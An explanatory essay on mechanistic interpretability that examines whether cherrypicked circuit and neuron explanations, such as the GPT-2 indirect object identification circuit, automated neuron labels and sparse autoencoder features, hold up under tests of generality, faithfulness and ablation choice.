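# Are selected mechanistic explanations useful for predicting or controlling AI models?

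## What makes an explanation true, cherrypicked or practical?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets. Nobody writes down the rules it follows, so engineers can read every weight and every intermediate result and still not know how the network gets from a photograph to the label "fox", or from half a sentence to the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. They identify the parts of a trained network that produce some behaviour and say what each part computes, which gives a mechanistic explanation. They have published many of these explanations, mostly about neurons and tasks they chose themselves, and critics inside and outside the field doubt that the explanations help anyone predict or change what a model does.

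The smallest part in these explanations is the neuron, a unit whose output on a given input is a single number, its activation. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process all the positions in parallel. Transformers also have attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. A feature is a property of the input that the network's activations track, such as a curved edge or a repeated name. Sometimes one neuron tracks one feature, but often a feature is spread over many neurons, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections proposed as the source of a given behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) built a research programme on this vocabulary, proposing that networks contain meaningful features,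 that interpretable circuits connect those features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models.

A mechanistic explanation must do more than describe a model well. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires it to describe the network itself rather than the product around it, refer to things really present in the network, trace a causal chain without gaps, and be falsifiable. The paper also distinguishes matching a model's outputs from matching its internal steps. Two programs can return the same sorted list by different procedures, so an account of one would correctly predict the other's output but misdescribe how the other program works. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes two finer distinctions. A network may carry information that it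 never uses, so decoding a name from some activations does not show that the name affects the output. And if changing a component changes the behaviour, that shows the component matters but not what it does.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model was found in GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time.

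A person could complete these sentences in three steps: find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model does roughly this, and assigned the steps to particular attention heads. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for subject) move that record to the end of the sentence, where they make the next group, the Name Mover Heads, attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads, including four other classes that support or oppose these steps.

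They found the circuit by working backwards from the output. At each stage, they ran the model on an IOI sentence, replaced selected activations with those from a similar sentence with three unrelated names, and checked whether the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. To test the circuit as a whole, they replaced the activations of the attention heads outside it with averages. The preference, measured as the difference between the model's scores for the two names, was still 87% of its original size.

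This was among the most detailed explanations of language models in 2022. It identifies parts and the function of each, and an experiment could show that it is wrong.

### A neuron for cats, foxes and cars

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an older example from image recognition, describes a way to draw what a neuron responds to. A computer starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. On its own, this process produces one extreme picture, so the article adds a term that rewards a set of pictures for differing from one another. For one unit in a middle layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, the set shows cats, foxes and cars. As a check, the article places real photographs that strongly activate the unit next to the generated pictures. It takes the mixture as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

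In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, used this neuron to make a general criticism. He thought it a very good hypothesis that the neuron responds to those kinds of thing, but argued that a few selected pictures cannot show that the list is complete, since a fourth or fifth kind of image might excite the neuron just as much. He added that the pictures cannot show that the understanding is practical, meaning that someone who has it can predict or control the network better than someone who does not. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) likewise argues that cherrypicked results do not demonstrate that anyone understands a neuron.

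Casper also worried that if researchers judge a method by its most attractive outputs, the field will improve best-case results, while safety work depends on the average or worst case.

He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, and named three uses that would count. The first is predicting how the system will handle unfamiliar inputs, for instance by designing an input that fools it or finding a hidden trigger that someone planted in it. The second is controlling the system by using the explanation to make an edit to the network that has the intended effect. The third is replacing all or part of the network, since a good enough explanation should let an engineer substitute something simpler that does the same work, such as a short program or a decision tree.

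An example from Casper shows how much evidence an interpretation needs. Suppose a picture generated for a neuron looks like a dog. This gives only an impression of what the neuron does. If the neuron also responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, Casper still calls the evidence weak, because a neuron could correlate with dogs while doing something more complicated. Now suppose that removing the neuron leaves the network unable to recognise dogs, including dogs unlike any in its training data, but that it does everything else as well as before. Someone has then used the interpretation to make a specific change to the network, and the change had the predicted effect.

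Three years earlier, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) had treated the same problem as one of scientific method in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that an evocative picture makes people feel they understand a network whether or not it represents the network faithfully. They proposed making claims that could be shown false, and demonstrated how by rewriting one claim several times. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network) cannot be shown false, because nobody can say what it would mean for something else to be the foundation. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" could be shown false but hardly ever will be, and it ignores how many selective neurons would appear by chance. A better version predicts that ablating selective neurons (replacing their activations with zero or another neutral value)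 lowers the network's accuracy. The version they call strong predicts where accuracy will fall and by how much. For example, ablating neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The strong version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons than on single ones, and the measurements that would favour it.

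Casper's standard overlaps with theirs but is not the same. The strong claim about curve neurons could pass every test and still be useless to an engineer. But it is difficult to see how an explanation could support reliable predictions if no evidence could count against it.

### Where selection enters

The familiar form of cherrypicking is selecting which examples to show. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit in an image classifier that responds to flowers, although none of the nine images that activate it most contains a flower. A reader who saw only those nine images would not learn that the unit responds to flowers. Leavitt and Morcos say that researchers who inspect images by eye may pick the striking ones unintentionally.

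Researchers choose a neuron before they choose examples of what activates it, and that choice can also make an accident look meaningful. Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer has 5,000 neurons and none of them detects anything a person would recognise, but each has a 1% chance that its top pictures look coherent by accident. Then about 50 neurons will look coherent (5,000 × 0.01). A researcher who browses the layer could publish the best six in a convincing figure, even though none of them detects anything recognisable. If the researcher had named one neuron before looking, a coherent set of pictures would have been a 1-in-100 surprise. The pictures might be identical in both cases, and a figure seldom reports how many neurons the researcher looked through. If 200 neurons looked coherent instead of 50, some of them would probably be detecting something real, but about a quarter could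 still be accidents.

The 1% is made up, but researchers can estimate the real rate by applying the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) did this with a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT and 300 film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found "responses" to human emotion in a dead fish because it deliberately did not correct for testing thousands of locations at once. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies such a correction to features from sparse autoencoders (second networks trained to split a model's activations into many rarely active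 features) and concludes that at most 10% of its 129 discoveries are false.

Researchers also choose what kind of unit to look for, such as individual neurons. Hu and colleagues advise treating that choice as a hypothesis, since a method that looks for neurons will report neurons even when the computation is spread across a population of them. A recent example is "hallucination neurons", a small set whose activations predict when a language model will state falsehoods. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that when many activations rise and fall together, one run of the selection procedure can return a small set that predicts well even though other neurons are also involved in the behaviour.

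Wang and colleagues say they chose the IOI task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", which seems sensible for an early attempt. But a search for an explanation is unusually likely to succeed on a task that a person can solve in three written steps. As Casper objected, people mostly use neural networks for tasks where nobody can write the steps down. Success on IOI therefore gives little idea of the success rate on other tasks.

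The choice of prompts also limits the explanation. All of Wang and colleagues' sentences follow their 15 templates, and Casper found an ordinary English sentence outside those templates that GPT-2 small completes correctly and the three-step recipe does not. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on its own IOI prompts, compared with the earlier 99.3%. Part of that gap may come from scoring, because the 99.3% counts an answer as correct if the model ranks "Mary" above "John", even if "Mary" is not its top answer. Either way, an explanation of how the model succeeds on one set of sentences need not account for its failures on another.

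The explanation a study finds can depend heavily on the choice of test. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran automated circuit discovery on GPT-2 small for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published implementations. The settings included how to ablate components, which prompts to use and how to measure whether a circuit is good enough. Mahale summarised each of the 7,561 resulting circuits as a simple statement of where in the model the behaviour sits and how many components it involves. Two of these circuits drawn at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in late layers.

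The choice of metric had the most influence, but fixing it only reduced disagreement to 59.4%. Some of the disagreement concerns circuit size, which the settings partly determine. When size was held constant and the statement left size out, pairs still disagreed about the location 27% of the time. At equal size, the discovered circuits agreed with one another more than random circuits did, so they were not noise. The study covers one model and one task, and it tests automated tools, not the circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand. Still, analysts who each tried a few settings and reported the most sensible-looking circuit could have reported quite different circuits.

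Researchers can also select among explanations. Méloux and colleagues collect cases in which several incompatible explanations fit the same observations, and note that explanations that agree on the observed data may disagree by any amount on new data. If someone picks the tidiest explanation, the observed data can't show whether that choice was good, because all of the explanations fit those data.

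Cherry-picking is difficult to detect afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies a different kind of explanation, which tells a person what would have had to be different for a decision to change. It finds that selective reporting can be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even to an auditor with extensive access, and recommends setting constraints beforehand. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) does this for circuits by fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that researchers can't quietly restate a failed claim in a weaker form. However, thresholds don't prevent researchers from choosing an unrepresentative task, because they usually choose the neuron or task before they fix the analysis.

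### Four properties of an explanation

People who say that an explanation "works" may mean any of four things. It may be true of the cases shown, meaning that the parts do what the explanation says on those inputs. It may be complete, meaning that it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour on those inputs. It may be general, meaning that it holds on inputs that weren't used to find or choose it. Or it may be practical in Casper's sense, meaning that it helps someone predict or control the model better than they could without it.

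*Feature Visualization* shows that a label can fit one picture without generalising or reliably guiding an intervention. For one unit, the plain method generates a picture that looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. "Dog-head detector" is a fair label for that picture, and the unit does respond to it. But when the method generates a varied set, some pictures have no eyes and one curves upward. What they share is a fur-like texture, so the label was incomplete. It also doesn't generalise to real photographs, since the unit responds to one of a spoon whose texture and colour resemble dog fur. An engineer could only guess whether removing the unit would stop the network from recognising dogs. The article itself corrects the label, which it could do only by looking beyond the first picture. A later study of the language model BERT found the same problem with sentences.

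Completeness can conflict with other goals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a faithful circuit may be too large for anyone to understand, while a minimal one may leave out variables that matter only on rare inputs, which may be the important ones for safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge an explanation relative to its purpose because how much a gap matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can accept a rougher account than someone who wants a guarantee, so an explanation can be far from complete and still be practical for some jobs. Exploratory work can also be worth doing before it has any use.

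An explanation can be general and still not practical. The three-step account of IOI predicts that GPT-2 small will output "Mary", and it will nearly always be right on new sentences from the same templates. But anyone who reads English could make the same predictions without it. To be practical in Casper's sense, the circuit has to let people learn something they couldn't learn from the sentence alone.

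Wang and colleagues used their circuit to look for inputs that would make the model fail. Since the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, they reasoned that repeating the other name as well should confuse it, and inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This was a successful and fairly specific prediction about unfamiliar inputs. But Wang and colleagues concede that the prompts are simple enough for someone to have found them without the circuit, given enough effort. Settling the circuit's practical value would require having people without it search for such failures for as long as they need, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

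## Does a neuron's label hold on inputs it was not drawn from?

Many mechanistic explanations are much smaller than the IOI circuit, consisting of a short label for one neuron, such as "dog heads" or "years". To write a label, a researcher usually runs many images or sentences through the network, sorts them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and looks for what the top ten or twenty have in common. Starting at the top is sensible because neurons tend to fire rarely, so a random sample would show little. But the top examples are a tiny, unusual part of what activates the neuron, and the label may describe only them.

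Suppose a neuron fires on 10,000 sentences in a collection. Of the 20 that activate it most, 19 mention boats, so a researcher labels it "boats". The label fits 95% of the sentences the researcher looked at, but only 800 of the 10,000 mention boats, so its recall, the share of all the firing inputs that it fits, is 8%. The neuron may also fail to fire on sentences that fit the label. If the collection has 1,000 sentences that mention boats, the neuron fires on 80% of them, and this share is the label's precision. Someone who used the label to predict when the neuron fires would be right about most sentences that mention boats but would miss the 9,200 other sentences that activate it.

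EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, illustrates the trade-off between precision and recall with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, because it also covers uses of "stop" where the feature doesn't fire. Narrowing the label to "stop after don't" gives high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't".

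Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a real neuron of this kind in the image classifier ResNet-50. Neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Labelling methods that use only the top images miss the dogs. To test whether the weaker responses matter, they set each neuron to zero and measured how the network's predictions changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for about 31%. A top image therefore matters seven or eight times as much as an average one, but nearly all of the effect comes from images that these labelling methods leave out.

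### One neuron, several meanings

A neuron's label can also depend on the collection of text used to find it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaningful neurons in BERT using 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 activations in BERT's final layer at the marker that opens the text, and treated each one as a neuron.

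On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher who had only one of these collections could have labeled the neuron confidently, but the label would have failed on the other two.

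Other neurons gave results similar to neuron 221's. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a neuron's top ten or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the random ones. However, the patterns changed with the source of the sentences, and a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted sentences by random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons, and both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the resulting sets. So in BERT, a coherent set of top sentences is no evidence that a neuron has a role of its own.

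Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each source covers a narrow range of English, so the most extreme sentences in each source lie in different regions of BERT's activation space. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which source a sentence came from. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences similar to the one furthest along a direction tend to lie far along it too. The top ten therefore tend to share a topic even if the direction does not track that topic. Third, people find patterns too easily. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 23 in 40.

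The most unusual 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of the top places, but the illusion persisted without those sentences.

Some directions keep a meaning across sources. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as the activation rose. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single source, and for 1.9% in all four. The 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, but most of the regularities in one source did not carry over to all the others. The experiment covers one model and mainly its last layer, though an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem.

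### Can people predict a unit's response?

A more direct test of an explanation is to ask people to use it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this with GoogLeNet, the classifier that contains the neuron for cats, foxes and cars. Participants saw images that strongly activate a unit and images that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The example images were sometimes synthetic pictures made by the method in *Feature Visualization* and sometimes ordinary photographs.

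Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 92% and answered faster with photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. In a second experiment, experts did no better than lay people.

This study also provides some evidence that cherrypicking did not make the published units wildly unrepresentative. Participants did only slightly better on units chosen for being interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, the experiment had only ten participants, so it could have missed a modest difference.

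However, the task was easy by design, because each pair contained one photograph from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. For the invented boat neuron, the equivalent test would compare a sentence about boats with one that doesn't activate the neuron, leaving the other 9,200 sentences untested. Oikarinen and Weng cite later work in which people found units much harder to understand when the test included more than the highest activations.

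In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann and Borowski (2021) tested whether people could predict what causes a unit's activation to change. They showed people a photograph with a square patch covered in one of two places and asked which patch would change the activation more. People were right 68% of the time with synthetic pictures and 60% without them. Simpler kinds of example helped at least as much as the synthetic pictures.

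### Simulation scoring

People cannot test every neuron in a language model, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. GPT-4 first reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, together with the activation at each token, and writes a short label. A simulator, also GPT-4, then receives the label and some further passages and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

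r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here *i* runs over the tokens, and ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so a simulator that predicts half the true activation everywhere still scores 1.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The company reported that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 but that the vast majority scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) teaching summary, *Automated Interpretability*, and scores were lower still in later layers and in larger models. A gallery of the labels scoring at least 0.8 would therefore look impressive but represent well under 1% of the neurons.

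Even those labels are less accurate than their scores suggest. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words and phrases that fit each label, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two and equals 1 only if both are perfect, averaged 0.56. Randomly paired labels and neurons scored zero, so the labels did contain information about their neurons.

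The errors were often simple. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. A neuron for colour words fired on violet and pink but not on magenta.

A label can score above 0.8 and still be wrong this often because Bills and colleagues computed the score on only ten passages, five that strongly activate the neuron and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but this lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5% (1 − 0.999⁵). Otherwise, the label gets a perfect score.

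Within the group of 300, Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the simulation score and F1 (−0.1). All 300 had similar, high scores, so the relationship could be stronger across a wider range of scores. Still, a researcher can't find the most accurate labels in this group by picking the ones with the highest scores.

Some labels are also too vague to test cleanly. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". One label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and careful readers could disagree about whether it covers a question mark.

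### Which scores can detect a wrong label?

Researchers have scored labels in many other ways, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 of them. It starts with a made-up neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table gives the scores of four possible labels. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures on which the neuron fires and the label fits, divided by the number on which the neuron fires, the label fits, or both.

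| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall alone cannot separate "pet" from "animal", and precision alone cannot separate "pet" from "dog". Only IoU picks out the right label.

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for metrics that score neuron labels. The missing-labels test randomly removes about half of the inputs that the correct label covers, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds about as many random wrong inputs as there were right ones, which makes it too broad. A useful metric should give the damaged label a lower score, and to pass, it had to do so for more than 90% of neurons. The researchers ran the checks on real neurons from vision and language models and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly.

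Five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed completely because adding wrong inputs to a label never lowered it. Precision failed the missing-labels test. Accuracy, the share of all inputs on which the label matches the neuron's activity, failed because most neurons are inactive on most inputs. If a neuron fires on 10 inputs out of 10,000, a label that covers those 10 plus 10 wrong ones still has an accuracy of 99.9%.

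Correlation passed only with evenly sampled inputs. With the mixture of top and random passages that Bills and colleagues used, it detected the extra labels for only 60% of real neurons, which fits what Huang and colleagues had found. In a further comparison on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of a classifier, ordinary correlation was the best metric for telling right labels from wrong ones.

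These checks affect a lot of published evidence, because in the usual human evaluation, raters see a neuron's top inputs and judge whether the label fits. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall. It does so only at the top of the activation range, where the invented "boats" label scored 95%. A better human test costs more. In the 2026 conference version, Oikarinen settled on three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 per label, and still expected an error of 20% to 25% in the estimated correlation. At that price, testing every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000.

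Oikarinen and colleagues present the checks as a minimum, and a metric that passes them can still mislead if the test inputs are too narrow. The label "questions about the meaning of songs" might score well for neuron 221 on any of the five metrics if every test sentence came from Quora.

### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

Since many neurons are polysemantic, researchers have increasingly labelled the features of sparse autoencoders instead, hoping that each feature will have a single meaning. But they still usually label a feature from examples that activate it. Some newer scoring tools address part of this problem. One listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, draws activating examples from across the feature's activation range, not only from the strongest activations.

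Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features fire on new text that resembles their examples. For each feature, they collected 15 activating passages, had a language model write 10 new passages with the same property, and measured the share that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity. This is close to precision as defined above, except that examples replace the label, so a badly worded label can't lower the score.

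The test used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of genuine activating passages, so bad test passages did not cause most of the failures.

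A well-labelled feature in this sample was therefore likely to be reliable. But Tian and colleagues had first excluded 79% of the features in this autoencoder, because they were rare or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The excluded features may well be less reliable.

Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" does not activate on a text about algebra because a narrower algebra feature activates instead. An engineer who used a "harmful requests" feature to monitor a model would miss the harmful requests that did not activate it, and the feature's activating examples would not reveal them.

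Rewording a text can turn off a feature. TopK, a common design, keeps only a fixed number of the most active features on each input. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) lists cases in which a paraphrase pushed a feature out of that set. One feature ranked 128th on a sentence about ad blockers and 134th on a close paraphrase. Another fell from 128th to 205th when "favorite color" became "most cherished color". These features were barely active on the original text, so the cases illustrate how the failure happens but don't measure how common it is.

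*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) retested five features chosen to represent personality traits, using 500 paraphrased pairs of texts per trait. The conscientiousness feature fired on 349 of the 500 positive texts and 20 of the 500 negative ones. The openness feature fired on 208 positive texts and 113 negative ones. Both features passed the thresholds that the researchers had set, and the researchers concluded that their method was robust. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to show that the features are related to the traits. But the openness feature missed 58% of the positive texts, and more than a third of the texts that activated it were negative.

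A good label may not show that the autoencoder has learned anything. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they held either the feature directions or the activation patterns to random values. The random versions scored about as well as the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and changing the model's behaviour through the features (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

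This resembles the BERT result, where random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. A label can still accurately describe when an arbitrary direction is active, but a high interpretability score is poor evidence that a feature is one of the units the model computes with.

### From the activation to the output

Even a perfect label of this kind describes only when a neuron fires. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or help them count sentences. The label would be the same in both cases, but removing the neuron would have different effects.

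Bills and colleagues proposed a score that takes the output into account. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs:

score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

A perfect simulation scores 1, and a label no more useful than the neuron's average activation scores 0. Atkinson and Feucht note that this score takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation.

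Oikarinen and Weng calculated a version of it for ResNet-50. Three earlier labelling methods averaged between 0.01 and 0.02. Their own method describes a neuron's whole range with a weighted list of concepts, such as snowmobile, ski and sled. It raised the correlation from 0.19, for the best earlier method, to 0.38, but it scored only 0.07 on the output test.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers made similar swaps in tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels changed the answer about as often as swapping neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations closely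 tracked the concept did much better, so a search could find neurons that held the information. In the first layer, the best fifth of the neurons produced 80% of the effect, but that fifth contained hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough. Even a correct label can therefore give an engineer almost no control over the answer, because many other neurons carry the same information.

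## What does removing a component show?

To find out whether a model uses a component, researchers intervene on it, most often by ablation, and observe the effect on the output. Ablating an attention head in a running transformer means replacing its output rather than simply removing it, because later layers still read a value there. Researchers have to choose the replacement value, and their choice can account for much of the result.

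### Choosing a replacement

Suppose an attention head outputs a single number (real heads output many). It outputs 10 when the repeated name comes first in an IOI sentence and 14 when it comes second, and later layers use the difference to pick the name that isn't repeated.

If a head outputs either 10 or 14 depending on the sentence, zero ablation replaces that output with 0, a value the later layers never received in training. Mean ablation replaces it with 12, the average over many sentences. Resampling runs the model on a randomly chosen sentence and copies the head's output from there, so the later layers receive the wrong value about half the time. Counterfactual ablation also copies from another sentence, but one written to match the original in everything except the relevant detail. Optimal ablation, proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), uses the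 constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. The search for this constant starts from the average and adjusts it step by step.

| Replacement | Value used | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component outputs nothing at all? |
| Mean | Average over a set of prompts | Does the model need what varies between these prompts? |
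| Resampling | Value from a random prompt | What happens if the component describes the wrong prompt? |
| Counterfactual | Value from a matched prompt | Does the model need this particular detail? |
| Optimal | Least damaging constant | How well could the model do with no information from the component? |

Two of these methods can give different results about whether a component matters, and both can be right. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection looks useless. Zero ablation destroys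 the information, so the connection looks essential. Which result is right depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. Similarly, zero ablation on IOI would pick out the parts that make GPT-2 small output a name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences would not, because it preserves the information those parts carry.

In an ablation, the value that replaces a component's output can also cause damage. Li and Janson call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information the component carried. A spoofed model may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive signals that conflict in ways that never occurred in training.

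Optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, can be used to estimate how much of the damage is spoofing. Like zero, mean and resampling ablation, it removes all the information the component carried about the prompt. Resampling averages the damage over many values, and that average can't be lower than the damage from the best single value. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must therefore come from the replacement. For the median component on IOI, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. So for a typical component, at least two thirds of the damage recorded by these standard methods was spoofing.

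Even the best constant may slightly distort what later layers compute, and researchers have to find a new one for each component and task. Resampling remains popular partly because it uses values that the component actually produces. It is also the basis of causal scrubbing, which tests a whole hypothesis at once.

### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

A component is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it makes the behaviour worse, at least when its output is replaced in that way, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when researchers ablate everything else. If two heads can each copy the right name without the other, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, because ablating just one changes nothing. A component that supplies each word's position might be necessary for IOI without being sufficient, and it would be just as necessary for many tasks that don't involve names.

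Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit came from a test of sufficiency, which kept the circuit's heads and replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages. Those averages were taken over sentences built on the same templates but with three different names, so they still carried whatever information those sentences have in common. The circuit was nearly sufficient when the averages supplied that information.

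Researchers sometimes run the test in reverse. They give the model an altered prompt, copy in the circuit's activations from the original prompt, and check whether the original answer comes back. Miller and colleagues point out that this test is less strict than ablating everything outside the circuit, because the copied signal can travel through outside connections that ablation would block.

### Measuring faithfulness

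Researchers usually report the result of a sufficiency test as a faithfulness score:

F = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here *m* is a measure of the behaviour. For IOI it is usually the logit difference, the model's logit (score) for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". m(model) is the value for the intact model, m(circuit) is the value with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(empty) is the value with everything ablated. We subtract m(empty) so that we don't credit the circuit with a preference that exists without it.

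Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.5 for the circuit. Then F = (3.5 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 3.0 / 3.5 ≈ 0.86. The circuit recovers 86% of the preference that the model's components add.

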